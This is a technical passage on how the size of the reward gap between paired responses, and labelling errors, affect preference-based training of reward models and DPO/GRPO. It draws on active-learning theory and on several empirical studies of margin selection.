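Castro and Nowak proved the classical result on this in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2008). In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, and in their setting it is looking for the boundary between two classes. They assume that the chance of a correct label exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the distance from the boundary raised to the power $\kappa - 1$. When $\kappa = 1$, this advantage over chance stays constant right up to the boundary. When $\kappa = 2$, it shrinks in proportion to the distance, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and larger values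 make the curve flatter near the boundary.

For a boundary on a line, a learner that chooses its $n$ queries can reduce its excess error (the errors beyond those of the best possible classifier) to the order of $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-2)}$, compared with $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-1)}$ for random sampling. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of one in a thousand takes about 1,000 chosen queries or 32,000 random ones when $\kappa = 2$, and 10,000 chosen or 100,000 random ones when $\kappa = 3$. The saving therefore drops from a factor of 32 to a factor of 10. When $\kappa = 1$, the excess error with chosen queries falls exponentially, as in the binary search with an error-free labeller.

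The table's 40% flip rate at a tie leaves $\kappa$ at 2 but cuts the slope of the recorded win rate to a fifth, so a learner needs 25 times as many labels on ties. A flip rate that rises steadily to one half at the tie is worse, because the recorded win rate's distance from 50% then grows only as the square of the gap, which makes $\kappa = 3$.

### When nobody knows the flip rate

The calculation so far assumes a learner that corrects for labelling errors, but ordinary reward models and DPO do not. They fit the recorded win rate $q$ as if it came from the Bradley-Terry model, so with plenty of data the fitted gap is the log-odds of $q$.

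| True gap | Fitted gap, 20% flipped everywhere | Fitted gap, flips concentrated near ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 3.66 |

Uniform errors cap the fitted gap at 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, so they distort the clear-gap pairs most. Concentrated errors leave those pairs almost unchanged. The order of the responses stays the same in both columns because the better response still wins more than half the time.

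Shen and colleagues, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, saw this pattern when they reversed labels at random in four preference datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted probabilities clustered closer to 50%. Flipped labels may do more harm to language models trained on them. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can cut alignment performance, measured by win rate, by 30%. This contrast may arise partly because accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, while preference training also responds to the size of the gap between them.

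A learner could try to estimate the flip rate along with the reward. It would need clear-gap pairs to do this, because the labels on ties split evenly whatever the flip rate. At a reward gap of 6, the lower-reward response should win only about one in 400 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, so nearly every reversal is an error. This use of clear-gap pairs is absent from the error-free theory. However, the flip rate estimated from clear-gap pairs applies to near-ties only if errors are equally common in both.

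With one label per pair, nobody can estimate each pair's flip rate without further assumptions. Xu and colleagues assume that it is a logistic function of the responses' lengths, of the probabilities the model gives them, and of the implicit margin, and they alternate between fitting that function and training the language model. For a pair with implicit margin $m$ and $p = \sigma(m)$, their loss multiplies the DPO weight by

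$$\frac{(1-2e)\,p}{(1-2e)\,p + e}$$

With a flip rate of 20%, the weight of a pair that the model orders strongly against the label, at a margin of −4, falls from 0.98 to 0.05. The weight of a pair at a margin of zero falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Pairs near the tie now get the largest weights, whereas plain DPO gives the largest weights to pairs the model orders against the label. At a flip rate of one half the weight is zero, and above one half the update reverses direction. Older corrections such as cDPO apply one rate to every pair, so they cannot single out suspect labels. The flexible version lets the rate vary by pair, but it relies partly on the model's own margins to decide which labels to distrust, so an early mistake can lead the model to discount the labels that would correct it.

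### Where the errors fall

Agreement about which response is better drops as the gap between the two narrows, wherever researchers have measured it. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, annotators chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was. A safety reward model agreed with them on 94.3% of the "significantly better" pairs in the safety test set, 76.3% of the "better" pairs, 65.7% of the "slightly better" pairs and 55.3% of the pairs marked "negligibly better" or unsure. For helpfulness, the figures were 80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7%. The annotators also agreed with one another more often when the two responses were more distinct.

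None of this proves that errors cluster near ties, because error-free Bradley-Terry labels would show the same decline. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) model choices by dividing the true gap by a noise level that varies between prompts. Doubling both the gap and the noise level leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a high agreement rate alone could reflect either a wide gap or a careful rater.

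Agreement on obvious pairs is more revealing because it limits how common errors that are equally likely on every pair can be. If every label had a 20% chance of being flipped, two raters would agree on only 68% of obvious pairs. Khorasani and colleagues checked HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset of human comparisons in which several annotators grade the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They set one annotator aside, kept the pair if all the others favoured the same response, and checked whether the absent annotator had favoured it too. The absent annotator agreed in 96.35% of cases where the others' average strength was 1.5 or lower, and in 100% of cases above that, over nearly 4,000 votes. With a uniform flip rate of 20%, agreement on obvious pairs with two other annotators would have been only about 76%. The test leaves out votes where the other annotators split, so these rates overstate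 agreement in the dataset as a whole. It also cannot detect an error that all the annotators share, such as a liking for long answers.

Language models acting as judges provide more direct evidence of error on close pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's agreement with human experts, excluding ties, rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in win rate between the two models being compared grew. In another test in the paper, GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, giving two very similar answers, and model judges compared them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in only 65% of cases. In 30% it picked whichever answer came first, and in 5% whichever came second. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.

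A verdict that depends on the order does not reflect quality, so it is a labelling error in the strict sense rather than Bradley-Terry chance variation. If a developer randomizes the order, the 35% of pairs that GPT-4 decided by position get random labels, for an average flip rate of 17.5% across all pairs. That is almost exactly the rate at which a tie becomes no more informative than an error-free pair with a gap of 2. These judges date from 2023, and the bias was less prominent in some of the paper's other comparisons. A developer can also remove much of the bias by having the model judge each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict.

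The cleanest test of labelling error in human raters is to ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgements on pairs of answers to people's own questions, one answer written with access to their personal details and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 of the judgements three days later. They chose the same side in 17 of the 29 cases they had first marked "slightly" better (58.6%), and in 34 of the 46 marked "much" better (73.9%). The difference is in the expected direction but is only about 1.4 standard errors. In some of the remaining cases, participants may have switched to "about the same", which the scale allowed. More surprisingly, even a strong stated preference may fail to recur a quarter of the time on matters of taste.

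Other results also show errors and disputes far from the tie. In HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues found probably reversed labels on pairs with strongly negative margins, not near-ties. Their ten reward models also differed least on pairs in the middle of the range. The standard deviation of the ten margins was 0.22 for the near-tie about a running routine, compared with 0.99 for the pair about a singer's address. The models thus mostly agreed in scoring these middle pairs as ties, although all ten were trained on the same data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models give similar score margins to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed. A filter that drops pairs with small score margins would therefore leave many disputed pairs in place.

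Even a method built to find close calls can have trouble separating them from wrong labels. *RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to decide which pairs to send to human annotators. In its experiments, the annotators' mistakes were mixed in with the hard pairs, so the wrong labels were more likely to carry over into later rounds. Overall, the evidence weighs against a large uniform flip rate in carefully annotated data, and position bias is one way errors gather near ties. But the evidence does not establish the shape of the curve well enough to say which gap is best.

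### Asking people questions they can answer

Designers of choice surveys faced this problem before language models existed. Huber and Zwerina argued in 1996 that the options in a question should have similar utility, because a choice between a good option and a bad one reveals little. Their argument assumes that respondents are equally consistent on every question. Critics replied that balanced questions are harder, so people answer them less consistently. Viney, Savage and Louviere compared survey designs in health care and reported in 2005 that a utility-balanced design increased the random variation in people's choices. In this report's terms, the two sides disagree about whether the flip rate depends on the gap.

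*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes, as the critics do, that label accuracy depends on the annotator's ability and on how different the answers are. It proves that comparing answers to different prompts improves the labels on average, provided that the quality of answers to each prompt follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution such as the bell curve. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes.

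*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, a search that halves the range would ask the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1, which hardly anyone could tell apart. Volume removal, a popular rule that tries to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible with each question, has this flaw in an extreme form. Bıyık and colleagues proved that its score is highest when the two options are identical, even though every candidate reward then predicts a 50% split and the answer eliminates nothing.

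Their replacement is mutual information, which favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the user finds easy to give, like the earlier pair whose gap was either +3 or −3. In four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users each, the robot learned the reward faster with this rule than with volume removal and received fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. The researchers then tested 15 people in two simulations and 12 with a physical robot, using 15 questions from each rule. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier in every setting. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

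The comparison method in these experiments has a known defect, so the results are stronger evidence against near-identical options than for obvious winners. Mutual information led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. The simulated users followed the Bradley-Terry model with no added errors, so the advantage does not depend on extra mistakes near ties. If people do make them, the case for easy questions becomes stronger. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), keeps the same balance between what a correct answer would reveal and how confidently a person can give it.

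Bıyık and colleagues also let users answer "About Equal". In their model, with a perception threshold of 1, a user who faces two equally good options gives this answer 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when "About Equal" was available. Many preference datasets instead force a choice, and they record a forced choice between equally good options in the same way as any other label.

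### Two biases that are supposed to cancel

Deng and colleagues defend clear-gap pairs on different grounds. Their argument concerns bias in the fitted reward, and it runs as follows.

Let the true gap of a pair be $g = \theta^{*\top} d$, with $g > 0$. The labeller uses an inaccurate reward, so the label follows $\sigma(g + \zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is an error from outside the model. Training settles on weights $\theta$ for which the predicted win rates match the recorded ones, on average over the data:

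$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(\theta^\top d) - \sigma(g+\zeta)\big)\,d\,\big] = 0$$

Above zero, the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so an error that lowers the gap reduces the win probability more than an equal error upwards raises it. Suppose the gap is 2 and the errors are +1 and −1. The win probabilities are then 95% and 73%, which average 84%, whereas the true gap gives 88%. With the true weights, the model therefore predicts more wins than the data contain, and training reduces the weights until the predictions match the data. In this example, the fitted gap is 1.67 instead of 2. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. In the extreme case, where the errors are much larger than the gap, labels are coin tosses and weights of zero fit them well.

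The proof requires errors that are small relative to the margin, but the inequality holds for errors of any size if they are symmetric around zero. It fails for errors that are biased in one direction. For example, a labeller who adds a bonus for length will raise the fitted weight on length, and rescaling all the weights cannot undo that.

A developer who keeps the pairs with the largest observed margins $g + \zeta$ gets pairs with wide true gaps, on which an error seldom changes the winner, but also pairs on which $\zeta$ happened to be positive. Their labels are more one-sided than the true gaps justify, so the fitted weights grow. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and propose that it offsets the shrinkage. Selection for positive errors appears in their own data, where pairs with the widest margin under one strong reward model were often ambiguous under another of similar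 quality. They therefore combine several scores before selecting.

Choosing a margin cut-off requires knowing the size of the labelling errors. Suppose every pair has a true gap of 1 and the error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the observed margins are 2 and 0. Training on all the pairs gives a fitted gap of 0.80, which is 20% too low, while training only on the pairs with a margin of 2 gives 2.0, which is 100% too high. To recover exactly 1, the developer would have to keep all the wide-margin pairs and 65% of the others. The share of the others to keep would be 80% with errors of ±0.5 and 48% with errors of ±2. The method of Deng and colleagues instead sets the cut-off by how many pairs the developer wants to keep.

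The correction can also go in the wrong direction. If errors flip 20% of labels at every gap, the fitted gap falls 43% short at a true gap of 1 and 67% short at a true gap of 4. Keeping the clear-gap pairs then makes the shrinkage worse, unless the flipped labels also have negative margins under the score and the developer removes them. In other cases, the developer may have used the same score to select the pairs and to label the winners. Every label then agrees with the score, and the loss may have no finite optimum, as with an error-free labeller. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and call for regularization or early stopping. The size of the weights then depends on when training stops, and there is no reason for it to match the true scale.

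Opposite biases sometimes offset each other by luck. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

If labelling errors shrink all reward gaps by the same proportion, lowering $\beta$ in DPO is a simpler remedy than selecting pairs, and it discards no data. If errors shrink the reward to 80% of its true size, lowering $\beta$ to 80% of its original value gives the same model as without the shrinkage, because only the ratio of the reward to $\beta$ matters. Deng and colleagues got a better model from a selected tenth of UltraFeedback than from the whole dataset. A more likely explanation for this is that the selection removed wrong or uninformative labels, which changing $\beta$ cannot do.

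## Experiments that set the gap when the pairs are built

A selected subset can beat the full dataset because its pairs have wider gaps or because fewer of its labels are wrong. Researchers who build their own pairs have a better chance of separating these two explanations. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them all, and decide how large the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses should be.

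### Easy and hard pairs under a perfect scorer

Wibisono and colleagues assume an oracle reward model whose scores are the true rewards, so there is no labelling error and a pair's score margin equals its true gap. They call a pair easy if the gap is wide and hard if it is narrow, and they compare the two kinds in reward model training, DPO and GRPO.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt several times, a reward model or an automatic check scores the answers, and each score $r_i$ is compared with the rest of its group:

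$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Earlier methods needed a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so in a group of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ by 0.1 or by 4. A near-tie therefore gets the same weight as an obvious win, much as it does at the start of DPO.

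Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially with smaller base models, and even when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on only the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, at a fifth of the post-training cost. The study's abstract reports no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear.

The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that comparisons near the boundary are the most useful when labels are error-free. That theory assumes the learner can represent the true reward exactly and only has to find the right weights. A small language model may be unable to represent what separates two nearly equal answers, in which case even a correct label would teach it little. The larger advantage of clear-gap pairs for small models fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

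The finding about noisy rewards is less surprising, because noise reverses the order of narrow-gap pairs far more often than wide-gap pairs. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the order flips in 36% of pairs with a true gap of 0.5 and in 0.2% of pairs with a true gap of 4.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) recommends spending a limited annotation budget for GRPO on the hardest tenth of the examples. This is compatible with a preference for clear-gap pairs, because "hard" describes the problem the model has to solve rather than the gap between two answers. If every answer in a group is correct, the scores have no spread and the group provides no training signal. With eight answers per prompt, a model that is right 95% of the time produces a mixture of right and wrong answers on only 34% of prompts, while a model that is right 30%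 of the time does so on 94%. Hard problems are useful here because they more often produce groups in which some answers are clearly better than others.

### Placing both responses on the reward scale

The usual way to build DPO data is to sample about five responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ranked prompts by difficulty, increased the number of samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Taking more samples widened the score margin, because the best response improved and the worst declined, but the trained model eventually got worse.

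To find out why, they sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for that prompt. They then picked seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and the ones nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, so they built one dataset for each pairing and trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's.

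In most cases the best pair was $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu-2\sigma$. Training on these pairs brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.18%, compared with 43.11% for the highest against the lowest of the 200 and 23.75% for the untrained model. A close pair near the top of the range, $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu+\sigma$, gave only 34.63%. No dataset made any model worse than it was before training, so even the close pairs gave some useful signal.

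A repeat with 400 samples per prompt on the same model gives a fuller picture. The table shows length-controlled win rates in per cent:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42 | |

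In the right-hand column, widening the margin from one standard deviation to two adds 11.6 points, while widening it from two to four adds only 3.9. A win rate near 50% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points before any adjustment for length, and the team trained each model once. The data therefore show that margins of about one standard deviation are much worse than the wider ones, but they don't establish a ranking among margins of two, three and four. We can't tell whether the best of these margins matches the information peak at moderate gaps, because there is no known way to convert the reward model's standard deviation into Bradley-Terry units.

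The table also shows that the margin is not the only thing that matters. If the scores are roughly symmetric, pairing the highest response with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gives about the same margin as pairing the one at $\mu+2\sigma$ with the lowest, yet the win rates are 49.09% and 39.35%, respectively. Widening the margin with a better chosen response did little harm, but widening it by the same amount with a worse rejected response lowered the win rate by about ten points. The quality of the rejected response, or some peculiarity of the very worst ones, must account for most of that difference.

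The drop may occur because the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses is often broken, for example cut off or off topic. A model can learn to avoid such responses without learning what makes a good answer better than an ordinary one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on outliers. As evidence, they report that the highest-against-lowest dataset reached the lowest training loss of the six they tracked, although other datasets produced better models. When the highest response was paired with a close one at $\mu+2\sigma$, the loss barely fell, which suggests that the model could not tell the two apart.

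Rejected responses at $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ gave 44.10% and 43.61%, close to the 43.11% for the lowest-scoring response. These results add little evidence, because 200 draws from a normal distribution include on average only 0.27 below $\mu-3\sigma$, so the response nearest to that point is usually the lowest-scoring one.

In practice, they recommend using the worst of only five samples as the rejected response and the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen one. As $n$ rose from 5 to 200, all four models improved, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The gains also appeared with a second reward model. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it averages only $\mu-1.16\sigma$. The substitution works because the results in the table change little as the rejected response's score moves from $\mu$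 to $\mu-2\sigma$, at least when the chosen response is the highest-scoring one.

With 400 samples, the recipe reached 49.1%. An earlier team had reported 48.2% on the same starting model with the ordinary recipe, which pairs the best of five samples with the worst. Xiao and colleagues got 3 points less with that ordinary recipe. Results from separate training pipelines therefore often differ by a few points, and comparisons within one pipeline are stronger evidence.

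### What best-of-$N$ sampling does to the learned margin

The number of samples also changes how strongly the data push a model, even when the responses themselves stay the same. Suppose the chosen response is the best of $N$ samples, and the rejected one is another sample, drawn independently. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that score below $y$. A sample $y$ is the best of $N$ if the other $N-1$ all score below it, which has probability $F(y)^{N-1}$. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are therefore $[F(y_1)/F(y_2)]^{N-1}$.

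A reward model trained on such pairs learns the logarithm of these odds, if it has enough data and capacity:

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = (N-1)\,\big[\ln F(y_1) - \ln F(y_2)\big]$$

The learned margin grows linearly with $N$. Between a response that beats 90% of the model's responses and one that beats 50%, the learned margin is 0.59 for $N=2$, 2.35 for $N=5$ and 11.2 for $N=20$, although the true gap between them stays the same. Averaged over the training pairs, the learned margin is $(N-1)^2/N$, which rises from 3.2 at $N=5$ to 18 at $N=20$. Over the same range, the best response's actual lead over the average one rises only from 1.2 to 1.9 standard deviations of the score.

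This happens because, under the Bradley-Terry loss, a more predictable winner implies a larger quality gap. With large $N$, a response of middling quality is almost never chosen, so the model learns to treat it as far worse than the best. The sampling rule causes this, even if no judge thought the difference was large.

For DPO, the target probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by $F(y)^{(N-1)/\beta}$ and rescaled. This is the distribution produced by returning the best of $1+(N-1)/\beta$ reference samples. With $\beta=0.1$, the target is best-of-41 for $N=5$ and best-of-191 for $N=20$. Real training stops far short of such targets, but changing the sampling budget $N$ at a fixed $\beta$ still changes the strength of optimization as well as the pairs. Keeping the target constant would require raising $\beta$ in proportion to $N-1$.

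Best-against-worst pairs are a more extreme case. The chosen response always has the higher score, so, as with an error-free labeller, the implicit margin keeps growing until training ends. Xiao and colleagues kept $\beta$ the same as the number of samples, $n$, grew. They attribute the decline to the score margin of a best-against-worst pair, which grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, saturating the logistic function and weakening the training signal. But the DPO loss contains the implicit margin, which starts at zero however far apart the scores are, so the function saturates only after the model has learned to separate the pair.

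### Why wide margins speed up training

Clear-gap pairs do have an advantage early in training. Suppose that the scorer's reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^{*\top}\phi$, and that the implicit margin of a pair is approximately $\beta\,\theta^\top d$, where $d$ is the feature difference and $\theta$ starts at zero. Every pair then has a weight of one half, and the first step of size $\eta$ moves $\theta$ by

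$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,\beta\;\bar{d}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average feature difference, chosen minus rejected. The part of $\bar d$ that points along $\theta^*$ is the average score margin divided by the length of $\theta^*$. Pairs with an average margin of 4 therefore move the model four times as far in the direction of the scorer's reward as pairs with an average margin of 1.

The margins must also be consistent. Differences unrelated to the score cancel out if they vary from pair to pair, but add up if the pairs share them. For example, if the chosen responses are nearly always longer, the first step also teaches the model to write longer answers. Among near-ties, the difference along $\theta^*$ is close to zero, so any other difference the pairs share dominates the step.

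The calculation predicts the speed of training but not where it ends. As the implicit margins grow, the weights shrink, so pairs that a model quickly separates stop contributing to training. This is consistent with the results on the best-against-worst dataset, where the training loss fell the most without a matching gain in win rate.

In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward, a model of human preferences between images. They then trained with a version of DPO for image models on all six pairs, on only the pair with the largest score margin, or on only the pair with the smallest. Training on the largest-margin pairs improved the model fastest and gave the best final result. Training on the smallest-margin pairs improved it slowly, and training on all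 pairs fell in between.

The model that Chen and colleagues trained only on small-margin pairs still improved, though slowly. This result supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that such pairs degrade performance. Selecting pairs by margin also changes which images the model learns to imitate. In an example from the paper, four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The largest-margin pair teaches the model to produce the one good image. The smallest-margin pair contains the two worst images, so it teaches the model to prefer one poor image to another.

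In the same example, a group method can use all four images without treating the poor ones as meaningfully different. Near the start of training, adding up the six pairwise comparisons gives the images weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3 by rank, which rewards the second image even though it is almost as bad as the last. Chen and colleagues replace the ranks with standardized scores, using the same formula as GRPO. The weights become 1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64, so all three poor images get a similar negative weight. The model did better when trained this way on all the images than when trained on the largest-margin pairs alone. The small-margin pairs had done harm mainly because the pairwise loss exaggerated the differences between their images.

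### A stricter margin leaves fewer pairs and worse rejected responses

Experiments that raise a minimum margin, instead of placing each response at a set point, change several things at once. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tests several minimum margins for Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which aims for a model whose answers the judge prefers at least half the time against any other model's. In practice, each round is DPO on fresh pairs. The model answers each prompt five times, GPT-4o adds one answer, and GPT-4o then rates all six from 0 to 6. Each answer that scores at least 5 is paired, as the chosen response, with every answer that scores lower by at least the required margin.

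There is a separate theoretical reason to use wide margins in DNO. Its exact loss trains the model to match the probability that one answer beats the other, whereas the DPO approximation treats the better answer as a certain winner. The resulting error is large if the correct target is 55% but small if it is 98%. Keeping only clear-gap pairs therefore makes the approximation safer, provided that a large difference in ratings means a near-certain win. Tsai and colleagues note that they did not measure whether this holds for their 0-to-6 scale.

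They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds at each of five minimum margins:

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

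Raising the margin from 1 to 5 removed almost 99% of the pairs, which cuts a single pass over the data from about 4,650 updates to fewer than 60 at a batch size of 32. The chosen responses stayed about equally good, so nearly all of the wider gap came from worse rejected responses. On this scale, a margin of 5 requires a rejected response that scored 0 or 1. GPT-4o's own response was the chosen one in about 30% of pairs at the two lowest margins and in 35% to 38% at the others.

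Despite these changes, the win rates span only 2.4 points. The starting model scored 31.71%. Each setting was run only once, and the standard error of an unadjusted win rate in this evaluation is up to 1.9 points, so the peak at a margin of 3 could easily be due to chance. The margin might not matter, or two effects might equally be cancelling out, if each clear-gap pair is more useful but far fewer are available.

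The strictest margin looks much more efficient per pair kept, since 1,815 pairs did about as well as 148,764, but final quality was about the same across the settings. A sweep with the same number of pairs at every margin would show whether a stricter margin makes each pair more useful.

The sweep also doesn't test near-ties. The margins are minimums, so the dataset for a margin of 1 also includes most of the wide gaps, and its average margin is already 2.1 points. Tsai and colleagues did not try training without a minimum margin, though they note that the method's original developers found filtering better than training on all pairs. GPT-4o wrote some of the answers, rated all of them, judged the final model, and supplied the baseline answers, so a model that had merely learned to write like GPT-4o could score well at any margin.

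### When one scorer sets both the gap and the label

In most of these designs, the same scores determine both which response is preferred and the size of the gap, so the scorer's worst mistakes look like clear-gap pairs. Wrong labels are still more common among small-margin pairs, so poor results from training on those pairs may come from the wrong labels rather than the narrow gap.

If the scores and true quality of responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, a pair whose scores are one standard deviation apart has the wrong winner 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% at four standard deviations. Moving from $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu+\sigma$ to $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu-2\sigma$ would therefore both widen the true gap and remove nearly all the labelling errors. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues cannot separate these two effects. The oracle in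 the study by Wibisono and colleagues can, and easier pairs still gave better results there, so wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation.

Even with an oracle, the gap cannot change on its own, because widening it requires a better chosen response, a worse rejected one, or both. DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, so the quality of the chosen response can matter apart from the gap. Xiao and colleagues found that when the rejected response stayed at $\mu-2\sigma$, results improved as the chosen response moved up the scale. Either the wider margin or the better examples could explain this. To isolate the margin, an experiment would need to vary it while holding the average quality of the two responses fixed, for instance by comparing a pair at $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu-\sigma$ with a pair at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$. Even then, the chosen response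 would be better in the wider pair.

It is also possible to set the gap without a scorer, by telling the model how well to answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, did this for reward models trained on labels from an AI system instead of people. They built three kinds of pairs:

- *Contrastive pairs* contain one response that the model wrote under instructions to answer well and one that it wrote under instructions to answer badly. These are the easy pairs, and the instructions supply the label.
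- *Bridging pairs* contain one response written under such instructions and one ordinary response. They are of intermediate difficulty, and the instructions again supply the label.
- *Random pairs* contain two ordinary responses, often of similar quality. They are the hard pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter model labels them.

The instructions did not always work, and the failure rate for pairs of the same intended difficulty depended heavily on the model that wrote them. When GPT-4o checked the bridging pairs, it preferred the supposedly worse response in 11% to 15% of those written by a 2-billion-parameter model, 4% to 9% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1% to 3% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

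The researchers trained a reward model on the same number of pairs from each kind of data, then used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the base model. The table shows win rates averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters |
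|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| Random only | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| All three kinds, hard to easy | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| All three kinds, stages in random order | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| All three kinds, easy to hard | 91.0% | 93.3% |

Here the hard pairs did slightly better than the easy ones, unlike in the other experiments. The order was the same for the 32-billion-parameter model, with 89.3% for contrastive pairs and 91.3% for random ones. The advantage of hard pairs was smallest for the 2-billion-parameter model, where it was within the variation between runs. This agrees with Wibisono and colleagues' finding that small models benefit most from easy pairs, although the two studies disagree about which kind is better overall.

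Several differences could explain the disagreement. Random pairs are not all near-ties, since two ordinary responses sometimes differ a lot. They also resemble the ordinary answers that the reward model has to score during reinforcement learning. A reward model trained only on contrastive pairs may have learned to recognize deliberately bad writing, which seldom occurs at that stage. This problem would come from how the responses were produced, so clear-gap pairs of naturally occurring responses may not have it.

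The order of training had a larger effect than the choice between easy and hard pairs. With the same pairs, going from easy to hard gave win rates 10 to 13 points higher on each task than going from hard to easy. Mixing the three kinds in a random order did not clearly improve on random pairs alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that the easy-to-hard order helps because clear comparisons give training a stable start, which then lets the model make use of noisier ones. The last stage may matter as much as the first, because the reversed order ends on contrastive pairs, which are least like the answers that the reward model will have to judge.

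## Filtering existing datasets by an outside score

Many teams train on preference data collected by others. They can't choose how far apart the two responses in a pair are, but they can score both with a reward model and keep only some of the pairs. Because the label and the score come from different sources, the score margin can be negative, meaning that the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. In experiments that separate negative margins from near-ties, the negative margins have done far more damage.

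### Ten slices of HH-RLHF

In January 2024, Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by signed margin, averaged over their ten reward models, and split them into ten equal groups of about 15,000 pairs. They trained a new 7-billion-parameter reward model on each group and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

Reward models trained on the two lowest slices, where the margins were negative, were less accurate than chance. Those trained on the next two, with margins around zero, were about 50% accurate. The other six slices were quite useful for training, although the top one did not give the best result. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest slices, those pairs became useful as well.

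The model trained on the top slice overfit. Its training loss soon fell to almost zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to surface patterns. For example, a model trained on many pairs like the one about the singer's home address could learn to reward any refusal. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, kept the training loss from falling so low and improved accuracy considerably.

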